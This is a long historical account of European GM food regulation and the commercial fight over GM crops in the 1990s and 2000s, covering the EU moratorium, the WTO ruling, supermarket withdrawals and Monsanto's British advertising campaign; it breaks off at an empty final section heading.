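BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but it showed people that official assurances about food safety could fail. Approval of a GM food relies on the same kind of assurance: a committee of experts finds no evidence of harm, officials tell the public that the food is safe, and hardly anyone can check. Consumer and environmental groups said the assurances about BSE had failed because scientists ignored consumers' safety and because industrial farming was inherently dangerous. Both charges were easy to apply to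 GM crops.

The crisis seems to have hardened doubts that people already had. *Unsound Science?* (Levidow, 2001) cites a study of European focus groups in which participants said the crisis confirmed their views about the limits of science and the weakness of regulation. They also believed that governments had not applied its lesson to GM food. The European Parliament used the crisis to make the Commission hand responsibility for food safety to its consumer directorate.

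### The maize that most ministers opposed

Ciba-Geigy, a Swiss company that soon merged into Novartis, had applied through France to sell a maize that made a Bt protein and tolerated the herbicide glufosinate. The plant also contained an inactive bacterial antibiotic-resistance gene left over from the laboratory. France backed the application, but other countries objected.

The committee voted in April 1996, a month after the British announcement. More countries supported the maize than opposed it, but they fell short of a qualified majority. The trade press linked the result to mad cow disease, as in BioCentury's *'Mad Cow' fallout hits corn* (1996), although some states had objected to the maize itself.

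In June most of the environment ministers spoke against the maize. Under the treaty, the Commission could still license it unless all 15 countries voted to stop it, as European Voice (1996), a Brussels weekly, explained. That prospect set off a row about the EU's "democratic deficit". Austria then submitted what it called new evidence of risk, and the environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, referred the maize to three scientific committees.

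The committees had not reached a definite opinion by November, when European Voice reported that American exporters were weeks away from shipping a harvest that included GM grain. In December all three gave favourable opinions on the maize, and the Commission approved it on the 18th. Britain was among the countries opposed, and some of its government scientists feared that the antibiotic gene could pass from animal feed to bacteria, according to The Independent.

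In its *Commission Decision of 23 January 1997* (1997), the European Commission found no reason to expect the maize to harm health or the environment, and no safety grounds for labelling it as genetically modified. It accepted that insects might become resistant to the Bt protein but did not count this as environmental damage, because farmers would still have other ways to kill them.

That last step was a judgement about farming as much as about science. Organic growers spray Bt on their crops and would lose it if insects became resistant, while farmers who use synthetic insecticides would lose much less. Levidow points out that the American EPA took the problem more seriously, despite its reputation for being lax. It registered Bt maize only for a limited time and made the companies monitor for resistance.

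European Voice reported that Austria invoked Article 16 within weeks and that Luxembourg followed. On 5 February 1997 France gave the formal consent that put the maize on the European market, but in the same month it barred its own farmers from sowing it for at least a year. Axel Kahn, the scientist who had led the government's work on the maize, resigned and told European Voice (1997) that his credibility with European colleagues had been "reduced to zero". On 8 April the European Parliament challenged the approval and called on the Commission to suspend it, in a resolution that Parltrack lists as *Resolution on genetically modified maize* (1997).

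A British minister told Parliament that the Austrian and Luxembourg bans were illegal unless those countries had new safety information, and that they had provided none (Hansard, 1997). The Commission's scientific committees also rejected the two countries' case, and the Commission proposed to make them lift the bans, along with a similar one in Italy. In November 1997 the committee of member states postponed its vote at Austria's request, with British support, according to Hansard. Environment ministers postponed it again in June 1998, partly to wait for the European Parliament's opinion, but the Parliament's environment committee then recommended giving none, according to European Voice. By then, the procedure was more than a year past its three-month limit.

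The Commission followed the law and its scientific advice throughout. But the law let it overrule most of the EU's environment ministers on a food question nine months after the BSE announcement, and the Commission lacked the political strength to enforce its decision.

### The companies ask for a faster procedure

By 1993 the biotechnology companies were better organised, and they pressed the Commission to streamline approvals and bring them into line with practice elsewhere. The first result of this lobbying was the Novel Foods Regulation, which took effect in May 1997. It allowed the maker of a GM food that was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one to submit a scientific justification for that claim instead of a full risk assessment. This was close to the FDA's 1992 policy.

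The companies had also opposed compulsory labels, but the regulation required one if a novel food's characteristics differed from those of its ordinary counterpart. It did not cover the soybean and maize that the EU had already approved, and retailers were by then turning against these crops because they had arrived unlabelled. The EU therefore made separate rules for them. From 1998, food made from either crop needed a label if tests could find the altered DNA or protein, and in 2000 the EU set a threshold of 1 percent.

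In February 1998 the Commission proposed to revise the 1990 directive. BioWorld, a trade publication, wrote that the proposal came "after long pressure from industry for a more user-friendly regulatory framework". The plan would have sped up the approval of low-risk products. In return, approvals would expire after seven years, and companies would have to monitor products after they went on sale. That spring the Commission approved four more GM crops, BioWorld reported. One was Monsanto's MON810 maize, the only GM crop that European farmers still grow.

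It was a poor time to reopen the law, because the revision had to go through the environment ministers, who had opposed the Swiss maize. In June 1999 they agreed a text that was much stricter than the Commission's plan. It widened the risk assessment, added fuller labelling rules and gave the member states more say in the committee that settled objections.

### How five countries stopped approvals

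At the same meeting, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would use their powers to block any new approval until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden made a milder declaration, quoted in edie's *EU: Environment Ministers Freeze GMO authorisations*, promising "a thoroughly precautionary approach" and no approvals until someone had shown that a product did no harm. Only Britain, Ireland, Portugal and Spain signed neither. The EU had not approved any GM product since October 1998.

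Five countries were enough to block a decision because votes were weighted. The 15 member states had 87 votes between them and a qualified majority was 62, so any group with 26 votes could block. France and Italy had ten each, Greece five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two, for a total of 30.

Blocking the vote should only have delayed a decision, because once ministers had been deadlocked for three months, the directive obliged the Commission to adopt its own proposal, as it had done with the maize. The five countries could therefore keep up a moratorium only as long as the Commission chose not to act. The United States later told the World Trade Organization (WTO) that nine applications had stalled at the Commission even though the EU's scientific committee on plants had found no evidence of likely harm in any of them. Its submission, reprinted in the WTO's *European Communities* (2006),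 also quotes EU officials, including the environment commissioner, Margot Wallström. She called the moratorium "illegal and not justified" and said of the EU's conduct, "we just simply decline to take a decision". The United States chose these quotations to support its case, but Wallström had no reason to exaggerate her own institution's fault.

European companies suffered as well. Novartis and AgrEvo had products awaiting approval or under national bans, and EU approval no longer guaranteed a European market.

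### What the new rules require

The Parliament passed the revised directive in February 2001 by 338 votes to 52, and it became the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001). Applicants must now assess indirect and delayed effects as well as direct and immediate ones, including the effects of changes in farming practice such as heavier herbicide use. The directive also introduced today's monitoring duty and ten-year permits, and phases out antibiotic-resistance genes that could do harm. Michael Meacher, Britain's environment minister, told the British Parliament that the text also set clear timetables for decisions, which would "make it easier for industry to invest and plan", according to Hansard (1999).

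It did not restart approvals. Austria joined the original five countries in vowing to do "everything in their power" to block new ones until the traceability and labelling rules were ready, as edie reported.

Those rules came in two complementary regulations in 2003. Regulation 1829/2003 covers food and animal feed and made the European Food Safety Authority responsible for assessing the risks. Any food or feed made from a GM crop needs a label, even if processing has destroyed all trace of the altered DNA, as it does in refined soybean oil. Accidental or technically unavoidable traces of an approved GM crop are exempt, up to 0.9 percent of each ingredient. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label.

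Regulators cannot use a laboratory test to enforce labels on oil that contains no DNA, so the second regulation, Regulation 1830/2003, relies on paperwork. Every business that handles a GM product must tell the next one in writing what the product is and keep the record for five years. These records would also allow a recall if a product turned out to be dangerous.

Skogstad's interviews show how the two sides came to agree on compulsory labels. The companies, represented in Brussels by their trade association EuropaBio, learned that they could not dismiss the public's worries while opinion was so heavily against them, and they hoped labels would reopen the market. Greenpeace and its allies accepted that they would not get a ban, but expected labels to achieve nearly the same thing because shoppers would refuse to buy labelled products. The campaigners turned out to be closer to right, at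 least for packaged food.

The companies had a practical reason to give way. Without common rules they could get no new approvals, and one country after another was banning crops that had already been approved. A strict procedure at least offered a date for a decision and a permit that was supposed to be valid in every member state. The environment directorate had offered the same bargain in the 1980s, but the industry turned it down. The companies had probably not come to like strict regulation, since Skogstad describes labels as a condition for restarting approvals, and EuropaBio was still arguing for rules closer to those of world trade law. The industry also avoided liability for damage to health or the environment, which it had good reason to fear. The Parliament rejected a proposal in April 2000 to impose it on producers of GM food, and the Greens called the rejection a "capitulation"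 to commercial interests, according to press reports summarised by IATP (2000), an American farm policy group.

In April 2004 ministers voted on a GM sweet corn from Syngenta, another Swiss company. Six countries voted in favour, six voted against, and Belgium, Germany and Spain abstained (Times Higher Education, 2004). Under the voting weights then in force, the supporters had 35 of the 62 votes they needed. This time the Commission used its power and approved the corn on 19 May, with a compulsory label, ending the moratorium.

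### What the WTO condemned

The United States, Canada and Argentina had begun a case against the EU at the WTO in May 2003. They relied mainly on a health and safety agreement that lets countries restrict imports to protect health, but only on the basis of scientific risk assessments. The EU replied that no moratorium existed, although its own commissioners had said one did. It also argued that scientists were struggling to keep up with the new products.

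The panel of trade experts found against the EU in September 2006, on narrower grounds than people often suppose. According to the summary published by the WTO (2006), it ruled on three things:

| What the complainants challenged | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| The general moratorium, June 1999 to August 2003 | It existed, and it caused "undue delay" in the EU's approval procedures |
| The handling of 27 individual products | Undue delay for 24 of them |
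| National bans on products the EU had approved | All in breach, because none rested on an adequate risk assessment |

The panel rejected the complainants' other claims about the moratorium, including that it lacked scientific evidence and discriminated between products. It treated the moratorium as a failure to finish a procedure. It did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it left the EU's approval system in place. It also declined to settle the legal status of the precautionary principle, according to a trade report reposted by Our World Is Not for Sale, a campaign network. The panel recommended no action on the general moratorium because the EU had approved a product after the case began.

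Skogstad concludes more broadly that the ruling endorsed the view that GM risks can be known and assessed scientifically. That interpretation fits the part of the ruling on national bans. The EU's own committees had assessed those crops and found no grounds for a ban, so Austria and the other countries could not claim that the evidence was insufficient. The interpretation fits the rest of the ruling less well, because the panel objected to the EU's refusal to decide and did not require it to approve the crops.

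The ruling did not end the bans either. In June 2005, while the case was still running, 22 of the 25 member states voted to keep the existing bans. CORDIS reported that this was the first time ministers had reached a qualified majority against the Commission on GM crops. In December 2006, less than three months after the ruling, they voted to let Austria keep its bans on two kinds of maize. Only Britain, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Sweden sided with the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Ministers send contentious Austrian GMO safeguards dossier to Commission* (2006).

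The EU resumed approvals, mostly for import. By December 2010 it had told the WTO of 34 approvals since the panel was set up, while the United States complained that the EU had approved none since August (WTO 2010).

### The right to refuse

In July 2010 the Commission proposed to let each country decide whether to allow cultivation. Four years later ministers reached the political agreement described in the Council of the EU's *Environment Council, 12 June 2014* (2014), and Directive 2015/412 became law the next year. A government may now cite reasons such as land use or social and economic effects to restrict or prohibit the cultivation of a crop that the EU has approved. It can also ask a company with a pending application to exclude the country's territory.

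The change let governments be more honest about why they banned GM crops. Under Article 16 and the rules that replaced it, a government that did not want GM crops had to claim that they were dangerous, and the EU's scientists then contradicted it. Now a government that opts out of cultivation does not have to allege any risk, although emergency bans still need evidence of a serious risk, as a European court has since confirmed.

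The opt-out brought back the patchwork of national rules that the 1990 law was supposed to prevent. Companies had accepted labels, tracing and ten-year permits in exchange for access to a common market, but there was no longer a common market for seed. The opt-out does not cover imports, so GM soybeans can still enter every member state as animal feed.

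## How did campaigners win over Europe's supermarkets, and what did Monsanto's advertising do?

Supermarkets kept Monsanto's GM soybean out of European food. The EU had approved the soybean before the moratorium, so the moratorium did not block it. Between 1998 and 2000, most of western Europe's large chains removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, although no law required this and no regulator had found the ingredients unsafe.

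### An unlabelled harvest

American farmers harvested their first commercial crop of Roundup Ready soybeans in autumn 1996. It made up about 2 percent of the country's soybean harvest, a British agriculture minister told Parliament that December (Hansard, 1996). Farmers and processors mixed the GM beans with the rest because keeping them apart would have been difficult and expensive (Arthur, *Focus*, 1998). Soya went into about 60 percent of processed food, and Britain bought most of its soya from the United States. Shoppers who wanted to avoid the GM beans could not tell which bread, margarine or chocolate contained them.

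The first shipments of mixed modified and unmodified beans reached Germany and the Netherlands that autumn. Sainsbury and Asda, two of Britain's largest supermarket chains, said they were working with suppliers to find unmodified beans, The Independent reported, and the frozen food chain Iceland told Greenpeace that Monsanto had been "irresponsible". The two biggest Swiss food retailers demanded that the United States identify its modified beans. The German units of Unilever and Nestlé, two of the world's largest food manufacturers, refused to use any of that year's American crop, according to India Environment Portal's *Mean bean*. Modified beans made up 2 percent of that crop.

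H. H. Kroner of EuroCommerce, which represents European retailers, told a Washington press conference that American farmers could lose their European market unless they separated and labelled GM grain, In Motion Magazine reported. Europe was then buying more than $2 billion of American maize and soybeans a year. Jeremy Rifkin's foundation sponsored the event, so retailers and campaigners were appearing together more than a year before any chain withdrew GM food.

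Malcolm Walker, founder of the supermarket chain Iceland, recalls in *We really were Doing It Right on GM food* (2019) that Monsanto and the American Soybean Association argued that nobody could separate GM soybeans from conventional ones. Separation was possible but added costs, which would probably have been lowest in 1996, when farmers had planted only about a million acres of GM soybeans out of 65 million. By 1999 the GM share of the American soybean area had reached 47 percent, according to Monsanto's figures in *Agricultural Biotechnology*. Monsanto also had a reason not to want separation, since Sainsbury and Asda were looking for unmodified beans and would have bought them.

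### Why supermarkets gave way

Campaigners had spent two decades trying to change laws, with mixed results. In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, the sociologist Rachel Schurman (2004) argues that studies of protest movements pay too little attention to the industries protesters want to change. She uses the term "industry opportunity structure" for the economic, organisational and cultural features of an industry that help or hinder campaigners trying to change how companies behave. In her view, the structure of the food industry was a primary reason the campaign against GM crops worked so well in Europe.

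A few large chains sold most of the groceries in countries such as Britain, so campaigners could change what millions of people ate by persuading those chains' managers.

Those chains also competed through their own brands. A shopper who dislikes an ingredient in a Sainsbury's own-brand biscuit blames Sainsbury's rather than a separate manufacturer, and may trust its soup and bread less too. Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*, found that the growth of own brands had made retailers more vulnerable to consumers' worries for this reason. Own brands also gave the chains a new way to compete, because a chain could advertise its whole range as free of GM ingredients.

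GM soya was cheap and easy to replace. A biscuit contains a little soya oil or flour, and the manufacturer could buy soya from another country or use a different oil. A supermarket chain that dropped GM soya lost hardly any customers, since people who did not mind it would not miss it. Keeping it could drive away the people who did mind and gained the chain almost nothing, because the savings from GM beans went to farmers.

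Once a supermarket chain had decided against GM ingredients, its suppliers had little choice but to follow. Mohorčich, summarising a later book by Schurman and the political scientist William Munro, explains that each business in the food chain depends on the one that buys from it, so pressure moves from the shop back towards the farm. The supermarket tells the biscuit maker to avoid GM ingredients, and the biscuit maker tells the company that crushes the beans. That company offers farmers more for ordinary beans or refuses the GM ones, and the seed company then sells less seed.

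Animal feed offers a rough test of this explanation. Livestock eat far more soya and maize than people do, so replacing GM feed costs much more. Campaigners objected to GM feed too. Tesco promised to use only non-GM feed, and Marks & Spencer introduced a range of meat and eggs from animals fed without GM grain. But Walker says Iceland and most other retailers now accept GM feed because keeping it separate became prohibitively expensive. Cost may not be the only reason, since shoppers also could not see what an animal had eaten.

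The theory is weaker on timing. Europe's chains were already large and had their own brands in 1996, yet two of them started selling a GM tomato paste that year. The structure of the industry can explain why the chains moved so fast once they thought shoppers were turning against GM food, but not why shoppers turned against it.

Campaigners closed much of the European food market to GM soya, but they did not stop Monsanto from selling the seed. *The Pharmageddon Riddle* (Specter, 2000) reports that in late summer 1999 Archer Daniels Midland, a huge American grain processor, told its suppliers to separate GM crops from ordinary ones. But American farmers could still sell to buyers at home and in countries that did not object to GM crops, and they planted more GM soybeans every year from 1996 to 1999. The American Soybean Association's *ASA calls EU traceability labeling review a whitewash*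 says the value of American soya exports to the EU fell 65 percent between 1997 and 2004, and blames European labelling rules. The association was attacking those rules at the time, and export values also depend on prices and on competition from Brazil.

### From Iceland to Unilever

In March 1998 Iceland announced that all its own-label food would be free of GM ingredients by 1 May. Walker calls this a personal decision, made because he believed companies were foisting GM food on people who did not understand the possible risks. His technical manager was appalled and said it could not be done, but eventually found other supplies of soya.

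Walker also insists that he was not acting for commercial gain, though he says the policy certainly raised sales. Commercial gain is hard to separate from his other motives. Iceland was smaller than its main rivals and wanted to be known as the only big food retailer offering a choice, according to The Independent's *Experts approve genetically altered tomatoes*.

Walker remembers the other chains being indifferent at first and then lining up behind Iceland "very quickly". Records from the time suggest they hesitated for longer. In the last week of September 1998, six months after the announcement, researchers working for Monsanto interviewed senior staff at Marks & Spencer, Waitrose, Tesco, CWS, Asda and Safeway. Someone later leaked their report to Greenpeace, and edie's *Leaked memo shows "collapse of public support" for GM crops* quotes it at length. One retailer was fairly confident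 that people would come to accept GM food. Others saw an even chance of "losing to the pressure groups", or thought shops might decide against GM food as they had against irradiation, a food safety treatment. The researchers judged that the chains were "right on the edge" and would welcome a moratorium, preferably one imposed by the government, because they would then not have to decide themselves.

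The retailers were also angry with Monsanto because they believed it had left them to win over the public for a product they had never asked for. BioWorld reported that one retailer told the interviewers the industry had chosen "a terribly bad way" to begin, by putting genetic engineering into commodity crops that people could not avoid. These interviews are some of the best evidence that Monsanto's conduct made a difference, because the retailers were speaking privately to the company's own researchers and most retailers interviewed were still selling GM food.

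By the end of 1999 every British chain had promised to keep GM ingredients out of its own-brand products. Sainsbury and Marks & Spencer had joined a buying consortium with Carrefour of France, Migros of Switzerland, Delhaize of Belgium and others to find non-GM grain. Levidow and Bijman point out that the members cooperated partly to avoid competing with each other over "non-GM" products. The British chain Iceland had gained an advantage by acting first, but it lost that advantage when the others followed, and no chain could then charge extra.

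The policy also spread to places where there had been less protest. French retailers owned all or part of three of Spain's largest chains and extended their policy to them. By early 2000 Spanish food retailers had adopted a policy of excluding GM ingredients, even though Spain was growing more GM maize than any other European country. In mid-1999 the two largest Dutch retailers asked their own-brand suppliers only to label any GM ingredient, but most suppliers changed their recipes instead.

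Manufacturers followed the shops. Nestlé promised to exclude GM ingredients as far as practically possible wherever the public demanded it, but did not list the countries. In May 2000 Unilever announced that it would stop using GM ingredients in Europe, but reserved the right to bring them back if they were safe, approved and wanted by consumers.

### A tomato paste with a label

On 4 February 1996, months before the soybeans arrived, Sainsbury announced that a GM tomato paste was on sale in 100 of its supermarkets, according to the Sainsbury Archive's *"Genetically Modified Tomato Puree" press release* (1996). Safeway, another chain, sold it too. The British company Zeneca had developed the tomato, which was cheaper to turn into paste because it softened slowly, like the Flavr Savr.

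Zeneca and the two chains did almost everything that critics later accused Monsanto of failing to do. The cans were prominently labelled as containing genetically modified tomatoes. The shops provided leaflets explaining the technology and stocked ordinary paste on the same shelf, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. The GM paste was also about 17 percent cheaper by weight, because a can cost the same as an ordinary one but held 21 percent more, according to IATP.

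At one point the GM tomato paste had half the market in the chains that stocked it. Shoppers bought more than 1.8 million cans between 1996 and early 1999, according to *The case of the FLAVR SAVR tomato* (Bruening and Lyons, 2000). Don Grierson, a scientist who worked on the tomato, told Times Higher Education (*A puree genius at his work*) that he thought the label was the key to the paste's success because it recognised people's "right to know".

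The sales show that a clear label did not frighten most British shoppers in 1996 and 1997. It is unclear whether the label won people over, because the paste was also cheaper and stood next to an alternative, and nobody sold an unlabelled version for comparison. The contrast with soya suggests that the label may have helped. In September 1997, Midgley wrote in *Unnaturally concerned* that shoppers had seemed unconcerned about the paste, while the unlabelled beans had caused a public row.

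Sales of the paste fell steeply in autumn 1998. Bruening and Lyons, citing a House of Commons committee, link the fall to a television programme broadcast that August. In it Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, described rats that had eaten GM potatoes. According to Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto complains to TV watchdog over World in Action* (1998), the programme reported that the potatoes had stunted the rats' growth and damaged their immune systems. Later analysis of Pusztai's data did not support these conclusions. The potatoes were also unrelated to Zeneca's tomatoes, except that both were genetically modified.

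Sainsbury and Safeway then declared their own brands free of GM ingredients and stopped selling the paste. They were responding to some customers' concerns and did not claim that anything was wrong with the paste. A company can be honest about its product and still suffer when people lose confidence in the whole technology. By late 1998 the label may have hurt sales, since it showed worried shoppers which cans to avoid.

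### "A matter of opinions"

In June 1998, Monsanto began a summer of full-page advertisements in British newspapers. In the headline, it called food biotechnology "a matter of opinions" and added, "Monsanto believes you should hear all of them." The text described GM crops as a way to grow more food with less pesticide, according to Reuters Events' *Monsanto was hit by a negative media frenzy in the UK*. Some advertisements included Greenpeace's web address.

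BioWorld put the cost of Monsanto's advertising at £1 million, or about $1.6 million. A figure of $5 million also circulates, which may include spending in other countries, since Spinwatch's *Selling a Revolution*, a campaigner's account, describes the advertising as Europe-wide.

Prince Charles published an article against GM food in the Daily Telegraph almost as soon as Monsanto's advertising campaign started. He warned that nobody knew the long-term consequences for health or the environment, or how to clean up if something went wrong. George Monbiot, a Guardian columnist who had opposed GM food for years, was delighted (*Counter-spun*, 1998). He thought the advertisements were dishonest because Monsanto would go ahead with its plans whatever people replied. He wrote that the company, "having let the horse out", was inviting people to discuss whether to shut the stable door.

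Events the next year showed that Monbiot had overstated Monsanto's power, but he had found the weakness in the campaign. The company did not say what it would change if people objected, just as it had not in its 1986 plan to recruit critics as advisers. Readers could visit Greenpeace's website and decide that Greenpeace was right, but they still could not find out which biscuits contained GM soya.

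More than 30 people and groups complained to the Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's watchdog. In February 1999 The Observer obtained a draft of its ruling. The newspaper reported, in an article reposted in GMWatch's *Monsanto's shameful record of false advertising*, that the authority had condemned claims as "wrong, unproven, misleading and confusing". The final ruling, that August, was milder. The authority upheld four complaints and rejected the others, including some about environmental benefits, for which it thought Monsanto had enough evidence. Monsanto described the four in a statement that IATP reposted:

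| What the advertisements said or implied | What the authority objected to |
|---|---|
| More than 20 countries, including Britain, had approved Monsanto's GM potatoes (one complaint) and tomatoes (another) | The total covered all of the company's GM products, and did not apply to each of these crops |
| Monsanto had tested its GM crops for safety for 20 years | It had evidence for only 16 years |
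| Academics regarded genetic engineering as an extension of ordinary plant breeding | The quotations were accurate, but the advertisements did not make clear that experts disagreed |

The Independent's *Watchdog tells Monsanto to stop making GM safety claim* explained that before 1983 Monsanto's scientists had been developing their methods and had not studied effects on people or the environment. Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto ads make complaints top 10* reported that the advertising watchdog's annual report counted 81 upheld complaints. That is probably the number of people who complained about these points. Monsanto apologised and said it had corrected the claims about potatoes and tomatoes before it heard of the complaints.

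Monsanto promised readers all the opinions but left out the experts who disagreed with it, and it added four years to its record of safety testing. It could easily have avoided both mistakes. None of the errors in its advertising meant that the food was unsafe.

### Did the advertisements backfire?

Arthur reported that 44 percent of people opposed GM food before Monsanto's advertising campaign and 51 percent opposed it afterwards. People often cite those figures as proof that the advertisements increased opposition. Greenpeace called the campaign "disastrous" in *Consumers, Food Producers and Retailers Say "No!" to Genetically Engineered Products*.

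The numbers come from the leaked report, which Greenberg Research, an American polling firm, had prepared for Monsanto. BioWorld's account of it gives more detail:

| Share of the British public | October 1997 | May 1998 | September 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found GM food unacceptable | 38% | not given | 51% |
| Had a negative view of the term "genetic modification" | 36% | 44% | 50% |

The 44 percent in this table comes from a different question than the 51 percent, so Arthur may have combined the two. Farmers Weekly's *Document leak hits Monsanto* (1998) gives another starting point, 35 percent, rising to 51 percent in twelve months. Opinion clearly got worse in every version.

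Public opinion of genetic modification was already getting worse before Monsanto's advertising campaign began. Dislike of the term "genetic modification" rose by eight points in the seven months to May. At that rate, it would have reached between 48 and 49 percent by September. The actual figure was 50 percent, a difference smaller than the normal margin of error in an opinion poll.

Iceland's ban took effect that May, Prince Charles published his article in June, and Pusztai's rat study was on television in August. Polls taken before and after all of these events cannot separate their effects from the effect of Monsanto's advertisements. To measure that, Monsanto could have advertised in only some regions and compared how opinion changed in each. It could also have compared people who had seen the advertisements with similar people who had not, though people who notice a company's advertisements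 may already differ from those who do not.

The same polls cannot show that the campaign was harmless, either. Arthur suggested, plausibly, that it drew attention to GM ingredients that shoppers had not known they were eating, but opinion might have fallen even further without it. Monsanto mainly wanted to reach what the leaked report called the "upper socio-economic segment" of British society, and Greenberg found growing support among members of parliament, civil servants and the "socio-economic elite". The advertisements may have persuaded their intended audience, although Monsanto was also lobbying many of these people directly.

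In Greenberg's focus groups, support fell when researchers told people that British food safety agencies had approved the seed. Monsanto had long counted on such approval to reassure people. In Britain after mad cow disease, it was having the opposite effect, and rewording the advertisements was unlikely to change that.

### Terminator seeds

While Monsanto was preparing its advertisements, campaigners found a new reason to oppose it. On 3 March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta & Pine Land, America's biggest cottonseed company, received a patent on a way to make plants produce sterile seeds. Once the plant was fully grown, a set of genetic switches would make it produce a toxic protein that stopped its seeds from germinating. Monsanto offered $1.9 billion for Delta & Pine Land that May.

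The Rural Advancement Foundation International, a Canadian group that campaigns for crop diversity, named the technology "Terminator" after the film's killer robot. The group's objection was about who controls seed. More than a billion people in poor countries depended on seed that farmers saved from one harvest to sow the next, and many could not afford to buy new seed every year.

There were reasonable arguments for sterile seed, though they did not answer the objection about poor farmers. Many farmers in rich countries already bought new hybrid seed each year, because the offspring of hybrids grow less well. A company that spends years developing a seed needs some way to stop people from copying it, as a software company does. Sterile seed could also have eased one of the main environmental worries about GM crops, since a plant whose seeds cannot grow is less likely to pass its genes to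 wild relatives. A poor farmer who kept using older varieties would have lost nothing at first, but she would have had fewer choices if seed companies had put all their improvements into sterile seed.

The most effective critic, Gordon Conway, supported GM crops. He was an agricultural ecologist who ran the Rockefeller Foundation, which had put more than $100 million into research on them. Monsanto invited him to address its board in Washington. Vidal (1999) dates the address to 14 July 1999, though Specter dates Conway's public appeal to June. Conway told the directors to give up the sterile-seed technology, share their data fully and "admit that you do not have all the answers". He had told the press beforehand what he would say, and the foundation published seven challenges to the company within hours.

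At first Monsanto issued only a short statement calling the meeting frank and productive. On 4 October Shapiro wrote to Conway that the company would not pursue the technology. Vidal calls the meeting "seminal", but between the meeting and the letter Deutsche Bank had also repeated its advice to sell Monsanto's shares, which had lost 35 percent of their value in a year while the American stock market rose by 30 percent. Conway's argument may have persuaded the company, or its falling share price may have made the argument harder to ignore.

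The concession gave up little. Monsanto had taken the blame for sterile seeds for more than a year, but nobody had yet made one that worked, and the company did not own the patent. It abandoned that purchase of Delta & Pine Land at the end of 1999, after an antitrust inquiry.

### Shapiro's apology

About two days after writing to Conway, Shapiro spoke by video link from America to a Greenpeace conference for business leaders in London. He still argued that the world could not grow enough food without biotechnology, but he admitted that people had understandably seen the company's confidence as "condescension or indeed arrogance". Monsanto had thought its job was to persuade, he said, and "too often we forgot to listen".

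Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain, accused Monsanto of "bullying" the public, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Genetically Modified Food Debate*. He offered to work with the company if it gave up GM crops and took up organic farming. Shapiro replied that if he was a bully, he did not feel like a successful one.

The speech is good evidence that Monsanto had behaved arrogantly, because its chief executive had little reason to say so if it were untrue. It is weaker evidence that arrogance caused the revolt. Shapiro apologised for how the company had talked, which was easier to change than what it sold, and Melchett's offer shows that better manners would not have satisfied Greenpeace. Shapiro's view of the dispute had not changed much. That same autumn he told Specter that the controversy had "nothing to do with biotechnology" and was about power, because his opponents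 wanted every new technology to go through them.

In December he gave Dow Jones (1999) another explanation, saying he wished Monsanto's first product had been a healthier cooking oil or a food with added vitamins, because consumers would then have seen a benefit. Some retailers had said much the same, and early sales of Zeneca's paste support it. But that paste was already off the shelves, so a benefit to shoppers could not have been enough on its own.

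### Doubts inside the companies

Protest can also change a company from within, even if its customers do not care. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) studied six large German drug companies between 1980 and 1990. Activists opposed the use of genetic engineering to make medicines such as insulin. They did not bring about a consumer boycott, and a 1990 German law allowed most of what they had opposed. Patients kept using genetically engineered medicines from abroad. Yet some of the companies that had led the field in the early 1980s fell behind.

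Weber and colleagues interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists, and read company documents and nearly 300 newspaper articles. They found that hardly anyone inside the companies accepted the activists' arguments. The protests worked by making it damaging to be associated with biotechnology. Executives who championed it seemed to be bringing trouble on the company, and colleagues in other divisions who wanted the money for their own projects could point to the public's objections. A former head of research said some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticise them.

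Activists also made investment riskier by challenging permits. Boehringer Mannheim waited a few months for permission to expand a plant in conservative Bavaria, while Hoechst waited at least four years in Frankfurt, where the Greens had joined the state government. By one executive's rule of thumb, launching a drug a year late cuts its total return by 30 percent, while overspending by half on development cuts it by 10 percent. In 1988 Hoechst's board decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany.

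Companies that made only medicines mostly persisted with biotechnology. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim saw it as the future of their business, and both launched new products in the 1990s. Hoechst, Bayer and BASF also made chemicals, so they could invest in something less controversial instead, and they launched fewer.

Six companies are too few to settle the matter, especially since the two most diversified, Hoechst and Bayer, were also the most heavily targeted. BASF had no strong champion of biotechnology, so it might have lagged even without protests. Schering is the most helpful case because it was based in Berlin, a centre of activism. It held back until new managers took over in 1989, decided to concentrate on medicines and bought two American biotechnology companies. That suggests a company's own priorities mattered as well as the protests.

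Something similar may have happened with GM crops, although Weber and colleagues did not study them. Novartis sold GM maize seed, but under pressure from Greenpeace it removed GM ingredients from its Gerber baby food. "We are not missionaries," its chief executive, Daniel Vasella, told Specter. "We sell things." Novartis and AstraZeneca, which Zeneca had become part of, could both rely on their drug businesses, and by the end of 1999 they were preparing to combine their agricultural divisions and spin them off.

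Monsanto had spent about $8 billion on seed and biotechnology companies and could not leave so easily. Melchett told Specter that Monsanto was "no worse than DuPont", an American rival, but that DuPont could survive without GM crops and Monsanto probably could not, which gave Greenpeace "an opportunity". Years later he told Reuters Events that Greenpeace had never campaigned against the company and that the real battleground was the retailers. He made the earlier remark closer to the events, and it is harder to dismiss. If it is accurate, Monsanto attracted so much of the protest partly because it depended on GM crops more than its rivals did.

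## Why did GM food stay on American shelves, and what came of the fight over labels?

By 1999 most processed food in American supermarkets contained ingredients from GM crops, yet only about a third of Americans knew that such food was on sale. Farmers sold the GM harvest through the same grain elevators as before, and processors turned it into oil, starch, syrup and lecithin for thousands of familiar products. The FDA's 1992 policy did not require these products to be labeled as GM.

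British shoppers had also bought unlabelled GM soya, but newspapers and campaigners soon told them about it. Most Americans were not told in this way, so their silence in the late 1990s is poor evidence that they approved. Their unfamiliarity with GM food also made the companies vulnerable, because the first thing many people heard about it was likely to be bad news.

### Caterpillars and taco shells

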